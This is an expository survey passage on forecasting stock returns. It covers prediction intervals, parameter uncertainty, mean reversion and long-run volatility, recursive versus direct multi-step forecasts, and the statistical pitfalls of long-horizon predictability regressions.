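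Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, do not assume any particular distribution. Their method adds a candidate value for the next outcome to the data as if it had happened, refits the models, and computes the errors on both the past data and the candidate. For an 80% interval, it keeps the candidate if more than 20% of these errors are at least as large as the candidate's. The interval consists of all the candidates it keeps.

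The method doesn't require any of the models to be correct, but for time series it requires the process behind the data to be stable. Qu and colleagues applied it to the average of twenty single-predictor regression forecasts of the equity premium, and the intervals contained the outcome about as often as intended. They also offer a version whose intervals widen when variance is high. Long horizons are harder because the method needs enough past forecast errors. A 95% interval has finite ends only with at least 19 past errors, and collecting these from separate ten-year periods would take 190 years.

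### Why simulated paths are often too close together

A forecaster can also simulate thousands of paths from a fitted model and take the range that contains the middle 80% of them. If every path uses the same estimated drift, the paths differ only in their shocks. In the random-walk example, their standard deviation at ten years is then 47% instead of the correct 52%. The 80% interval therefore contains the outcome only 76% of the time at ten years and 69% at thirty. A ten-year interval based on ten years of data contains it 64% of the time. Simulating more paths does not help, because it only measures the same wrong distribution more precisely.

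Avramov describes the remedy. For each simulated path, the forecaster draws a set of parameters from the range of values that are plausible given the data, then simulates the future return with those parameters. In the random-walk example, each path gets its own drift, drawn from a distribution centred on the estimate with a standard deviation of 2.1 points a year. The spread of the paths then matches the formula.

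A long history does not remove the problem if the horizon is also long. *Long Run Risk in Stationary Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2022) makes this point for models of several linked series, with a horizon that is a fixed fraction of the sample. In the random-walk formula, the drift error increases the variance by h/T times the variance from the shocks. Forecasting a fifth of the sample length ahead therefore adds 20%, whether the sample covers fifty years or five hundred.

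Models with more parameters leave more room for error. *Strategic mean-variance investing under mean-reverting stock returns* (2022) models the expected return as moving around a long-run average, and calculates volatility per year at each horizon for several sets of parameters. The results differ widely at long horizons, although all but one of the sets are within one standard error of the empirical estimates. A forecaster who simulates from only one set would miss most of that uncertainty.

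### Mean reversion

The random walk may also make long-horizon intervals too wide. *Analysis of a five-factor capital market model* (2022) criticizes the assumption that variance grows in proportion to the horizon, because it makes simulated distributions of a stock index very wide over long periods. The paper's own model allows the variance per year to change with the horizon. This variance can fall if stocks show mean reversion, meaning that an unexpectedly bad year tends to raise expected returns in later years.

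Avramov derives the effect for two years. Suppose the dividend yield d predicts the next year's return r:

r(t+1) = a + b d(t) + ε(t+1)

The dividend yield has unexpected changes η of its own. Seen from today, the second year's return contains both a shock ε and the effect b η of the first year's change in the dividend yield. The variance of the two-year return is therefore

2 var(ε) + b² var(η) + 2b cov(ε, η)

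When prices fall unexpectedly, the dividend yield usually rises because its denominator is the price, so the covariance is negative. Suppose ε has a standard deviation of 15%, b η has one of 2%, and their correlation is −0.9. The two-year variance is then 0.0450 + 0.0004 − 0.0054 = 0.0400, or 11% less than for two independent years. The 0.0004 term reflects today's uncertainty about next year's expected return, and it becomes much more important over decades.

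Researchers measure mean reversion with the variance ratio, which is the variance per year of long-horizon returns divided by the variance of one-year returns. For a random walk with a known drift, it is 1 at every horizon. In US stock returns after inflation from 1802 to 2007, Pástor and Stambaugh calculated a ratio of 0.28 at thirty years. Simulations of independent normal returns produced a ratio that low only about 1% of the time. This probability overstates the evidence because thirty years is one horizon chosen from many. The data also contain fewer than seven separate thirty-year periods.

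### Pástor and Stambaugh's five components

Pástor and Stambaugh (2012) conclude that stocks are substantially more volatile in the long run from an investor's perspective. They distinguish the true variance, which assumes that the investor knows the parameters of the process, from the predictive variance, which includes the investor's uncertainty about them. A forecast interval should account for that uncertainty, so its width should be based on the predictive variance.

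Pástor and Stambaugh model each year's return as an expected part plus an unexpected shock. The expected part follows a first-order autoregression with slope β. Investors cannot observe it directly, but they have three imperfect predictors of it: the dividend yield, the change in the long-term bond yield, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Pástor and Stambaugh use Bayesian methods, which start with a distribution of beliefs about the parameters, called a prior, and update it with the data.

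The table gives the variance per year, multiplied by 100, from the March 2011 revision of Pástor and Stambaugh's working paper. The corresponding figure for a one-year return is about 2.9.

| Component | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected shocks | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Mean reversion | −4.01 | −5.36 |
| Uncertainty about future expected returns | 2.86 | 5.31 |
| Uncertainty about the current expected return | 0.96 | 0.94 |
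| Estimation risk | 1.58 | 1.85 |
| Total | 3.99 | 5.34 |
| Ratio to one-year variance | 1.36 | 1.82 |

Expressed as standard deviations per year, the totals are 20% and 23%, compared with 17% for a single year. The variance per year is about 45% higher at thirty years than at one year.

Unexpected shocks are the random-walk component, so they add the same variance per year at every horizon. Mean reversion reduces the variance because bad shocks tend to raise later expected returns. But expected returns that move enough to offset past shocks will also keep moving in ways nobody can foresee today. By fifty years, this uncertainty about future expected returns cancels almost all of the reduction.

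The balance between these three components follows from a formula. If the investor knows the parameters and the current expected return, the variance per year over k years is

σ²(u) × [1 + 2dρA(k) + d²B(k)]

where σ²(u) is the variance of the unexpected shocks and ρ is the correlation between those shocks and changes in the expected return. The strength of predictability enters through

d² = (1 + β)/(1 − β) × R²/(1 − R²)

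where R² is the share of the variance of annual returns that the true expected return explains. A(k) and B(k) are both zero at one year and rise towards 1, but A(k), which governs mean reversion, rises faster. The most likely values in the study are roughly β = 0.9, R² = 0.1 and ρ = −0.9. With these values, the variance per year falls to about 34% of its one-year level at twenty years, then slowly climbs back towards 50%. An investor who knew everything in the formula would therefore find stocks much less volatile in the long run.

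Real investors do not know the current expected return. By the study's estimate, the three predictors most likely explain only about 30% of its variation. Because expected returns change slowly, a mistake about today's value affects the forecast for many years. Estimation risk comes from uncertainty about the parameters, including the long-run average return, which plays the same role as the drift in the random-walk formula. Even with 206 years of data and no predictability, uncertainty about that average by itself raises the variance per year by 24% at a fifty-year horizon.

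Parameter uncertainty affects the other components too. Pástor and Stambaugh estimate a 76% probability that the true variance per year is lower at thirty years than at one year. But some less likely parameter values imply a very high long-run variance, which raises the average. An investor can therefore think that stocks are probably less volatile per year over thirty years and still need a wider interval per year, because the interval has to account for the chance that this belief is wrong.

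The result holds for every set of priors tried, with ratios from 1.15 to 1.42 at 25 years and from 1.45 to 1.96 at 50. It is more sensitive to the assumption that the predictors are imperfect. With quarterly data from 1952 onwards, the 50-year ratio is 0.6 if the observed predictors capture the expected return perfectly. It rises to between 1.3 and 1.4 if investors allow for an unobserved predictor, even one they believe would add very little to the R² of a one-quarter forecast. Short-horizon forecasts therefore provide little test of whether the observed predictors are perfect.

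This disagreement matters little for a twelve-month forecast, because almost all of the one-year variance comes from unexpected shocks. In the second half of the sample, the variance per year fell as the horizon lengthened to seven years, and it exceeded its one-year level only at horizons beyond eighteen years.

Pástor and Stambaugh also cite surveys in which Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked chief financial officers to give ranges for the stock market's average annual return over one year and over ten years. If returns are independent and their average is known, the one-year standard deviation should be 3.2 times the ten-year one. In the officers' answers, the ratio averaged 1.54 across 33 surveys and never exceeded 2.14. Pástor and Stambaugh infer that the typical officer thinks ten-year returns have at least twice the variance per year of one-year returns. But the ratio would also be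 low if the officers' one-year ranges were simply too narrow, as people's stated ranges often are.

### Replies and evidence from other countries

*Are Stocks Riskier over the Long Run?* (Avramov, Cederburg and Lučivjanská, 2018) uses priors based on economic theories of why expected returns change. In habit-formation models, people compare their spending with what they are used to, and they demand a higher return for holding stocks when bad times bring their spending close to that level. In prospect-theory models, investors dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and recent losses can make them more cautious. Priors based on either theory strengthen the case for mean reversion and make stocks look safer over longer horizons. Priors based on long-run-risk models, in which economic growth has small but lasting shifts, imply weaker mean reversion and riskier stocks. Avramov concludes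 in his lecture notes that the historical sample is not informative enough to settle the question without theory.

Other researchers reversed the result with different assumptions. Carvalho, Lopes and McCulloch (2015), in *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks*, let volatility change over time and concluded that US stocks are less volatile in the long run. A later version, *On the Long-Run Volatility of Stocks*, uses Pástor and Stambaugh's framework for expected returns and reaches the same conclusion. Its authors consider their priors plausible and report that the models and priors fit the data. Jondeau, Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *When Are Stocks Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, found that requiring the expected equity premium never to be negative was enough to make the long-run variance per year lower. This restriction is reasonable if investors always demand some reward for risk, but it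 excludes periods when stocks are so overpriced that investors should expect them to do worse than safe debt.

All these studies of US data also rely on one country's history, which may be unusually favourable. According to an American Economic Association summary, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) found that US markets had been calmer over the previous hundred years than those of western Europe. They also found that low growth and high volatility tend to occur together and persist, even after excluding disasters such as the world wars and the Great Depression.

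Advisor Perspectives' *Long-Horizon Investing, Part 2* (2023) describes a study by Anarkulova and colleagues that resampled historical returns from many developed markets, using a method designed to allow for mean reversion. They estimated the chance of losing money after inflation over thirty years at more than 12%. If log real returns average 6% a year with a standard deviation of 15%, the random-walk formula gives a thirty-year chance of loss of 1.4% when the forecaster knows the average, and about 4% when the forecaster estimates it from fifty years of data. The 4% figure assumes that those fifty years were a fair sample of what could happen. If the forecaster chose the country because its market had done well, the estimated average is biased upwards, and even the interval widened for estimation error is centred too high.

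## Experiments comparing recursive and direct forecasts

A recursive forecast has more precise coefficients than a direct one, but it loses more accuracy when the one-month model is wrong. Marcellino and colleagues describe this trade-off precisely for autoregressions in which both methods use the same number of past values, called lags. If the true process has no more lags than the model, the two forecasts are equally accurate with unlimited data, and the recursive one is more accurate with limited data. If the true process has more lags, then with unlimited data the direct forecast is usually more accurate and never less accurate. Few economists believe that a short autoregression is exactly right, so theoretical papers tended to favour direct forecasts. In experiments with economic data, however, recursive forecasts were mostly more accurate.

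### The test on 170 US series

Marcellino, Stock and Watson used 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, covering output, employment, construction, interest rates, asset prices, wages and consumer prices. For most series they started forecasting in January 1979. Each month they refitted every model to the data up to then and forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They used four lags, twelve lags, or the number from zero to twelve that scored best on AIC or BIC, two standard criteria that favour a close fit and penalise extra coefficients, BIC more heavily.

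The table gives the mean squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the recursive forecast, averaged over all the series. Numbers above 1 favour recursion.

| Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Twelve | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

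Up to a year ahead, the errors of recursive and direct forecasts were within 3% of each other on average. At 24 months, the direct forecasts' errors were 5 to 10% higher on average, and at least 20% higher for one series in ten. Of the eight combinations of method and lag choice, the one with the smallest error was recursive for about 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months.

Direct forecasts probably did worse because their coefficients were estimated imprecisely. If so, they should improve as the history gets longer, and Marcellino and colleagues found a slight improvement in the second half of the test period. The problem should also be worse in models with more coefficients. When the researchers added a second series as a predictor, using 2,000 randomly drawn pairs, direct forecasts at 24 months were on average 6 to 16% worse than recursive ones.

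The data contained seven stock price indices, including the S&P composite, but the study reports no separate results for them. They are among the 135 series outside the group of prices, wages and money. At 24 months, direct forecasts of those series had errors 7 to 11% higher on average than recursive forecasts.

### The exception for prices, wages and money

Direct forecasts were often more accurate than recursive ones for the other 35 series, which measure consumer and producer prices, wages and the money supply. With four lags, their mean squared error was 13% lower on average at 12 months. With twelve lags, the advantage disappeared.

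Monthly inflation in these series behaves roughly like a slow trend plus a lot of temporary noise, so a good forecast has to average many past months. For clothing prices, Marcellino and colleagues estimated a model in which the change in inflation is almost exactly this month's shock minus 0.93 times last month's. The best forecast from such a model is a weighted average of past inflation, with weights that fall by 7% for each month further back. The latest four months get only 25% of the total weight, and the latest twelve get 58%. A four-lag model therefore misses most of the useful history, and a recursive forecast repeats that error at every step.

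Monthly stock returns show no obvious pattern of this kind, since Nau found no significant correlation between monthly changes in the S&P 500. But if stock prices slowly return to a trend, a direct regression might capture some of the effect that a short one-month model misses.

### Simulations in which the true process is known

In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2009) also tested both methods on artificial series, because nobody knows whether the one-month model is right for real data. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting.

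In one design, two outside variables both helped to predict the target one month ahead. Recursive forecasts were more accurate than direct ones at every multi-month horizon and every sample size, but the size of their advantage depended heavily on the amount of data. At 24 months, the direct forecast's mean squared error was 12% higher than the recursive forecast's with 60 months of data, but only 0.8% higher with 240. These figures are for a process that explained 20% of the target's variance and forecasts that used only the target's own past, with lags chosen by AIC.

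The other design is a chain of four variables in which the fourth helps to predict the third, the third the second, and the second the target. The fourth variable therefore takes three months to affect the target, and a forecaster who chooses predictors by their one-month fit will tend to leave it out. When the process explained 80% of the variance and the sample had 240 months, direct forecasts with outside predictors had an error 8% lower than recursive forecasts at six months. At 24 months, their error was 3% higher, and with only 60 months of data it was 29% higher. When the process explained only 20% of the variance, recursive forecasts were generally more accurate at all horizons. Stock returns are much less predictable than that, since a monthly R² of 0.5% is already respectable for them.

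In *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, Chevillon and Hendry (2004) set a stricter condition for direct forecasts to beat recursive ones in limited samples. They argue that the model must be wrong and the series must also be non-stationary, meaning that its average or variance changes over time, as with the level of a stock index. Their main examples are models that ignore a sudden shift in growth or a tendency of neighbouring shocks to offset each other. The chain simulation suggests that this condition is too strict, since direct forecasts did better there on stationary series when the predictors were poorly chosen.

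They also point out that a direct regression has a practical advantage because it needs only today's dividend yield. A recursive model that uses the dividend yield must forecast it too, and a bad forecast of it will make the return forecast worse.

Pesaran and colleagues then refitted the models for the 170 US series using only the latest ten or twenty years of data. With AIC, direct forecasts at 24 months had errors 22% higher on average than recursive forecasts with ten years of data, and about 11% higher with twenty. With BIC and twenty years, however, direct forecasts were better at every horizon from 3 to 24 months. BIC kept only about two predictors on average, which made the one-month models cruder and left the direct regressions with few coefficients to estimate. Among models that used only a series' own past, recursive ones with lags chosen by AIC still gave the most accurate forecasts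 at 12 and 24 months.

### When the two methods coincide

*When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* (McElroy, 2015) shows that direct and recursive forecasts differ almost entirely because they use different coefficients, rather than different formulas. If both methods use the same linear model with the same coefficients and unlimited past data, their forecasts are identical.

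Recursive and direct forecasts can differ slightly when they are based on a limited past. McElroy fitted a seasonal model to US women's clothing sales from 1992 to 2001 and forecast the next 72 months both ways. The two forecasts always differed by less than 0.0002 in log sales, or 0.02%.

The paths separated when McElroy chose the coefficients to minimise 12-month errors instead of one-month errors. The two coefficients changed from 0.39 and 0.45 to 0.07 and 0.91, which made the forecasts respond less to recent changes. The forecasts were also less accurate in this test, though he notes that a different test period could easily reverse the result. Coefficients fitted one month ahead adapt faster to a new trend, while those fitted twelve months ahead are less affected by small swings around a lasting trend, but a forecaster cannot know in advance which situation applies.

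For a random walk with drift, the two methods give nearly the same forecast even if each estimates the drift separately. The recursive forecast for a year is twelve times the average monthly log return. The direct forecast is the average of all the overlapping twelve-month log returns, which differs only because it gives less weight to the first and last eleven months of the history. With fifty years of data, this difference in weighting raises the direct forecast's mean squared error by about 0.02%. The choice of method therefore matters only to a forecaster who tries to predict departures from average growth.

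### Neural networks run for 336 steps

The linear models in these tests had small faults at worst. Yang's neural networks had much larger ones, and the results were very different. He trained both recursive networks and direct versions that predicted all 336 steps at once. Averaged over seven types of network, the direct versions had lower errors on all twenty series except the S&P 500, often by a wide margin.

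The table compares them with the recursive networks and with his remedy, damped summation, which gives earlier predicted changes progressively less weight. The errors are again in multiples of each series' standard deviation.

| Series | Recursive | Recursive, damped | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Nikkei | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Average of 12 financial and commodity series | 1.63 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

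For the two stock indices, the methods' errors differ by only a few percent, and neither method is always more accurate. Cryptocurrencies account for much of the recursive networks' high average error across the wider group, which includes these indices.

The recursive networks' excess error came from adding up biased changes, and training a network to predict one step ahead does little to remove such a bias. Suppose daily log returns have a standard deviation of 0.945%, which corresponds to 15% a year, and a network's predictions are 0.05 percentage points too high each day. The bias adds only 0.3% to the one-day mean squared error, so correcting it would barely reduce the error the network is trained to minimize. Over 336 days, the bias adds up to 16.8 percentage points, almost as much as the standard deviation of the accumulated shocks, and nearly doubles the mean squared error. Correcting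 it would therefore reduce the training error much more if the network were trained on the 336-day outcome.

Damping probably hurt the S&P 500 forecast because it removes real growth too. An index growing 6% a year should gain about 8 log points in 336 trading days, but damped summation reduces even a correct prediction of this gain to about 0.24 points, which is practically a forecast of no change. Damping also raised the average error of a linear autoregression, which did not have the networks' large bias, by 9.3% over the twenty series.

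The networks' errors fell steeply as Yang increased the damping, then levelled off at about the strength he recommends. This is little evidence that the networks forecast well, because with the strongest damping only the latest predicted change is left, so the forecast almost equals today's value. A no-change forecast would therefore probably have done about as well as the damped networks, but the results do not include its error.

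The difference between the S&P 500 and the Nikkei is also weak evidence about indices in general. Yang tested on the last fifth of each series. Even if an index had 25 years of daily data, the test would cover only five years, or fewer than four separate periods of 336 trading days.

### Six stock indices and a missing benchmark

*Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (Łapiński and Ziółkowski, 2025) gives separate results for stock indices, and direct forecasting seems to do much better in them. The test used daily data from July 2021 to July 2025, with 321 days for training and 720 for testing. The paper's forecast is a weighted average of several models: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a smoothed trend, a neural network and the median past growth rate.

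| Index | Ordinary recursive error | Error of their method |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 26% | 20% |
| FTSE | 14% | 11% |
| Hang Seng | 26% | 17% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 39% | 28% |
| Nikkei 225 | 14% | 15% |
| S&P 500 | 31% | 24% |

The errors are average absolute percentage errors. Their method reduced them by 20% on average, with the Nikkei as the only exception.

Łapiński and Ziółkowski use the term "direct forecasting" for a form of recursion. They forecast one month, add the forecasts to the training data as if they had happened, and refit the models. They repeat this after five months. In the other studies, a direct forecast comes from a model trained on actual outcomes many months ahead, but Łapiński and Ziółkowski train no such model.

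Refitting on forecasts also adds no information about the future. If a straight line is refitted to points that already lie on it, it does not change. Here the added points come from the average of all the models, so refitting pulls each model towards the others. That may help by restraining a model with an extreme trend, such as a quadratic curve that bends sharply upwards, but this improvement would not require any knowledge of where the market was going.

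Łapiński and Ziółkowski's only benchmark was the same combination of models without refitting. They did not compare their forecasts with a no-change forecast or report separate errors for the median growth rate, although it was already one of their models. With the 6% average growth and 15% standard deviation assumed earlier, a no-change forecast would miss by about 15% on average over a 720-day path, which is less than the S&P 500 errors of 31% and 24%. The test period may have been unusually hard to forecast, so this comparison does not prove that a no-change forecast would have been more accurate, but a 24% error is not clear evidence of skill.

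The six results are also not independent, because each index has one long forecast over the same period and stock markets tend to move together. A single worldwide rise or fall could have produced most of the improvement.

### A method can win without any information

None of these studies compares its stock-index forecasts with the historical average, so a better score for one method is not evidence that its forecasts carry information about future returns. Recursive forecasts can score better than direct ones even when returns are unpredictable.

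Suppose monthly returns are unpredictable apart from their drift, and a forecaster fits models with twelve lags to twenty years (240 months) of data. The true coefficients on past returns are all zero, but the estimates will differ from zero because returns in the sample are correlated with earlier returns by chance. Each estimated correlation has a variance of about 1/240, and each one used in the forecast adds about σ²/240 to the forecast's mean squared error, where σ² is the variance of a monthly return.

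The direct forecast for h months contains 12h such terms. The recursive model omits correlations between months more than twelve apart, so its forecast contains fewer. For any horizon of twelve months or more, it has 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78. The table gives the resulting increase in mean squared error as a share of the variance of the shocks. It leaves out the error in the drift, which is almost the same for both methods.

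| Horizon | Added error, recursive | Added error, direct | Direct error divided by recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.6% | 5.0% | 1.004 |
| 6 months | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.010 |
| 12 months | 2.7% | 5.0% | 1.022 |
| 24 months | 1.4% | 5.0% | 1.036 |

Recursive forecasts are more accurate than direct forecasts at every horizon, and their advantage grows with the horizon, as Marcellino and colleagues also found with twelve lags. But a forecast that ignored past returns and predicted only average growth would avoid the error that both methods add, and so would be more accurate than either at every horizon.

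## Whether historical regressions show more predictability at longer horizons

A forecast can beat the historical average only if some variable distinguishes better periods from worse ones in advance. The variables studied longest are valuation ratios, which compare share prices with companies' dividends or profits. Researchers test them by regressing past returns on the ratio at the start of each period. The regression includes a constant, so a market that merely tends to rise produces an R² of zero. But the R² is in-sample, meaning the same data are used to fit and test the equation. In the best-known regressions, R² is a few percent for one-year returns and more than 25% for returns over several years.

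### Dividend yields and earnings ratios

The dividend yield is a year's dividends divided by the share price. If investors start to demand higher returns, they will pay less for the same dividends, so the yield rises. A high yield should then precede high returns. Fama and French (1988), in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns*, tested this on New York Stock Exchange returns from 1927 to 1986 with the regression

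r(t, t+h) = a(h) + b(h) Y(t) + e(t, t+h)

where r is the log return over the next h months, dividends included, and Y is the yield. The table gives the R² for 1957 to 1986, with companies weighted by market value.

| Horizon | Returns before inflation | Returns after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 1% |
| 3 months | 5% | 3% |
| 1 year | 22% | 12% |
| 2 years | 45% | 25% |
| 3 years | 51% | 24% |
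| 4 years | 57% | 26% |

Over the full sample, a dividend yield one percentage point higher was associated with an after-inflation four-year return 14.4 log points higher, with a standard error of 4.4. The extra dividends explain at most about four of those points, so most of the predicted gain would also appear in a price index.

Campbell and Shiller's *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends* (1988) extended the test to ten-year returns, using the S&P index and its predecessors from 1871 to 1987. It also compared prices with earnings averaged over ten or thirty years, because a single year's earnings are a noisy measure of a company's value. These are its R² values for returns after inflation.

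| Predictor | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends / price | 3.9% | 11.0% | 26.6% |
| Last year's earnings / price | 1.9% | 9.0% | 29.6% |
| Ten-year average earnings / price | 4.0% | 11.1% | 40.1% |
| Thirty-year average earnings / price | 6.7% | 19.5% | 56.6% |

The ten-year figures were lower for returns in excess of short-term interest rates, at 18.4% for dividends and 48.0% for thirty-year earnings. Campbell and Shiller connected these results with earlier evidence that stock prices swing more than later dividends can justify. If prices move away from the value of future dividends and eventually come back, the gap will forecast long-run returns. They therefore argued that excess volatility and long-horizon predictability are the same phenomenon.

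### How a slow predictor gains power

In the earlier example of a model that predicts each month's return from the previous month's, the R² fell from 1% at one month to 0.09% at one year because a month's return helped predict only the next month or two. A valuation ratio changes slowly, so today's value helps predict returns over many future months.

Suppose that a predictor x, measured from its average, forecasts next month's return with coefficient b, and that a share φ of x survives from each month to the next. The forecast is b x for the first month, b φ x for the second and b φ² x for the third. The forecast for h months is the sum

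b x (1 + φ + … + φ^(h−1)) = b x S(h), where S(h) = (1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ)

Its variance is S(h)² times that of the one-month forecast. If the variance of returns grows in proportion to the horizon, dividing one by the other gives

R²(h) = R²(1) × S(h)²/h

With φ = 0.98, S(12) is 10.8 and S(12)²/12 is 9.7, so a one-month R² of 0.5%, which would be easy to miss, becomes almost 5% at a one-year horizon.

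| Horizon | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 1.4% |
| 12 months | 4.8% |
| 24 months | 7.7% |
| 5 years | 10.3% |
| 10 years | 8.7% |
| 20 years | 5.1% |

At first, the predictable part of the h-month return grows almost in proportion to h, so its variance grows almost in proportion to h². The variance of the whole return grows only in proportion to h, so the R² rises with the horizon until it peaks at about 62 months. After that, today's value of x predicts too little of each added month's return to offset the noise that month adds.

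Fama and French found another reason that R² rises with the horizon. From 1941 to 1986, an unexpected increase of one point in the dividend yield coincided with an immediate fall in prices of about 20 log points, while a yield one point higher preceded four-year returns almost 16 points higher. These losses are therefore partly temporary, and this mean reversion narrows long-horizon forecast intervals. Because the unexplained variance then grows more slowly than the horizon, R² rises faster than in the table. Fama and French left open whether expected returns change because investors rationally demand different compensation or because their moods change.

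The whole table follows from b and φ, so a forecaster can reproduce it by running a one-month model of returns and the dividend yield recursively. If that model is right, the five-year regression adds no information about returns beyond what is in the one-month regression.

### The same pattern when nothing is predictable

Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, showed that coefficients and R² should rise with the horizon in almost the same way whether or not returns are predictable. If returns are unpredictable, the one-year coefficient will still differ from zero by chance in any finite sample. They calculated that, given this one-year coefficient, the expected coefficient at h years is S(h) times as large, and the expected R² is S(h)²/h times the one-year R². These multipliers are the same as for real predictability.

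The reason is that long returns measured from successive starting dates overlap. Suppose the market does unusually well in one year when the dividend yield happens to be high. That year is part of five five-year returns, and because the yield changes slowly, it will have been high at the start of most of them too. One coincidence therefore enters the five-year regression about five times.

For the same reason, regressions at different horizons are almost copies of each other. If returns are unpredictable, the correlation between the one-year and two-year coefficient estimates is

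√((1 + φ)/2)

where φ is now the yearly persistence. For the dividend yield, Boudoukh and colleagues put φ at 0.953, which gives a correlation of 0.988. The correlation between the one-year and five-year estimates is 0.945.

They then simulated 75 years of data 100,000 times, using a predictor that was as persistent as the dividend yield but could not predict returns. In 66% of the simulations, the coefficient rose or fell steadily as the horizon lengthened from one year to five. If the five estimates were independent, this would happen less than 2% of the time. The next table compares the simulations with results for US stock returns from 1926 to 2004, with both shown as multiples of the one-year figure. The simulated averages leave out cases where the one-year figure was close to zero.

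| Horizon | Coefficient, US data | Coefficient, simulated | R², US data | R², simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.85 | 1.96 |
| 3 years | 2.98 | 2.80 | 3.07 | 2.88 |
| 4 years | 3.53 | 3.59 | 3.51 | 3.77 |
| 5 years | 3.99 | 4.32 | 4.02 | 4.61 |

In the US data, the R² rose from 5.2% at a one-year horizon to 20.8% at five years. The simulations imply that the five-year figure is no stronger evidence of predictability than the one-year figure.

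The matching pattern cannot show whether the one-year result was due to chance, because a real but slow-moving predictor produces the same multipliers as chance would. Boudoukh and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the pattern is evidence of chance.

With a persistent predictor and overlapping returns, chance alone would make the coefficients rise steadily with the horizon. Testing all five horizons together can separate real predictability from chance when the coefficients do not follow that pattern. In such a test, the dividend yield had a p-value of 0.18, so chance remained a plausible explanation. Two other predictors, whose coefficients did not rise steadily, had p-values of 0.01 or less. They were the net payout yield, which adds share buybacks to dividends and subtracts new share issues, and the proportion of companies' new financing that came from shares instead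 of debt.

### Stambaugh's bias

Even the one-year coefficient is too high on average. Stambaugh (1999) traced this to the share price being part of the dividend yield, which makes shocks to returns and to the yield negatively correlated.

Least squares also underestimates how persistent a slow-moving series is. It measures the series from its sample average, and a series tends to look as if it returns to that average faster than it really does. High yields in the sample therefore seem to be followed by falls in the yield, which usually come with rising prices. The regression attributes those price rises to the earlier high yields.

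If ε is the shock to the return and u the shock to the yield, the average error in the coefficient is approximately

bias ≈ −[cov(ε, u)/var(u)] × (1 + 3φ)/T

for T years of data. In the simulations of Boudoukh and colleagues, the ratio in square brackets is about −0.93. With φ = 0.953 and T = 75, the bias is 0.048. Their simulated figure was slightly higher, at 0.055, compared with an actual estimate of 0.131. At five years the simulated bias was 0.235 and the estimate 0.521. At both horizons, more than 40% of the estimated effect is what a useless predictor would show on average.

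But the bias does not explain the rising pattern. When the researchers removed the correlation between the shocks, which removes the bias, the coefficient still rose or fell steadily in 57% of the simulations. The size of the bias in the actual data is uncertain. Lewellen (2004) argued that it may be much smaller than Stambaugh's correction implies, because the true persistence cannot plausibly exceed 1. An estimate of persistence that is already very close to 1 therefore cannot be much too low.

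### Few separate periods

Fifty years of monthly data contain 541 overlapping five-year returns but only ten separate ones. Using all 541 helps a little. They carry about as much information as 14 separate returns when the predictor has a monthly persistence of 0.98, and about 12 when its persistence is 0.991, which is closer to that of a price-earnings ratio based on ten-year average earnings.

Campbell and Shiller's data covered fewer than twelve separate decades. With eleven independent observations, an unrelated predictor would have an R² above 36% one time in twenty. Allowing for the extra information in overlapping returns lowers this threshold to about 30%. The dividend ratio's R² of 26.6% is below both thresholds, although Campbell and Shiller's test put the probability of such a result at 0.1%. The 56.6% for thirty-year earnings exceeds both, but it was the best of three averaging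 periods and came from fewer than nine separate decades, because those earnings averages cannot start before 1901. Neither threshold is adjusted for Stambaugh's bias.

Ordinary t-statistics, which divide a coefficient by its standard error, hide this shortage. Hjalmarsson (2006), in *Inference in Long-Horizon Regressions*, derived a simple correction for very persistent predictors, which is to divide the t-statistic by √h. The reason can be seen by comparing two standard errors. If σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns, s that of the predictor and T the number of months, then

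standard error from the usual formula ≈ √h σ / (s√T)

actual standard error ≈ h σ / (s√T)

The usual standard-error formula treats the overlapping h-month returns as independent, each with variance hσ², so the standard error it gives grows with √h. But the h-month coefficient is roughly h times the one-month coefficient, so its actual standard error is roughly h times as large too. The reported t-statistic is therefore too large by a factor of √h, and dividing by √h corrects it. Without that correction, a one-month t-statistic of 1.5, which is not significant, would typically become 5.2 at twelve months and 11.6 at five years.

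The correction is too strict for less persistent predictors. With φ = 0.98, the five-year t-statistic is about 6.5 times too large, but the correction divides it by √60, or about 7.7. It also doesn't correct Stambaugh's bias, which Hjalmarsson adjusted for separately. After both adjustments, he found that the evidence for predictability in US data was generally stronger at short horizons than at long ones. It was also stronger for interest rates than for dividend or earnings ratios. Results from nine other countries were similar but weaker.

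### Corrected tests at each horizon

Nobody knows exactly how persistent a valuation ratio is, so a correction that depends on its persistence may be wrong. Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis (2022), in *Taking Stock of Long-Horizon Predictability Tests*, avoided this problem by constructing a substitute for each predictor. The substitute adds up the predictor's past changes but gives older changes less weight, at a rate the researchers choose. They therefore control its persistence, and the test is reliable whether the original ratio always returns to an average or wanders without limit. In simulations, the test rejected a true hypothesis of no predictability about 5% of the time, as intended, while the usual tests for overlapping data rejected it far too often at long horizons.

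They applied the test to US stock returns in excess of the Treasury bill rate from 1927 to 2017, at horizons of 1, 12, 36 and 60 months. The data for the interest-rate predictors started in 1952.

| Predictor | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividends / price | Not significant at any horizon |
| Earnings / price | Significant at short horizons, weaker at long ones |
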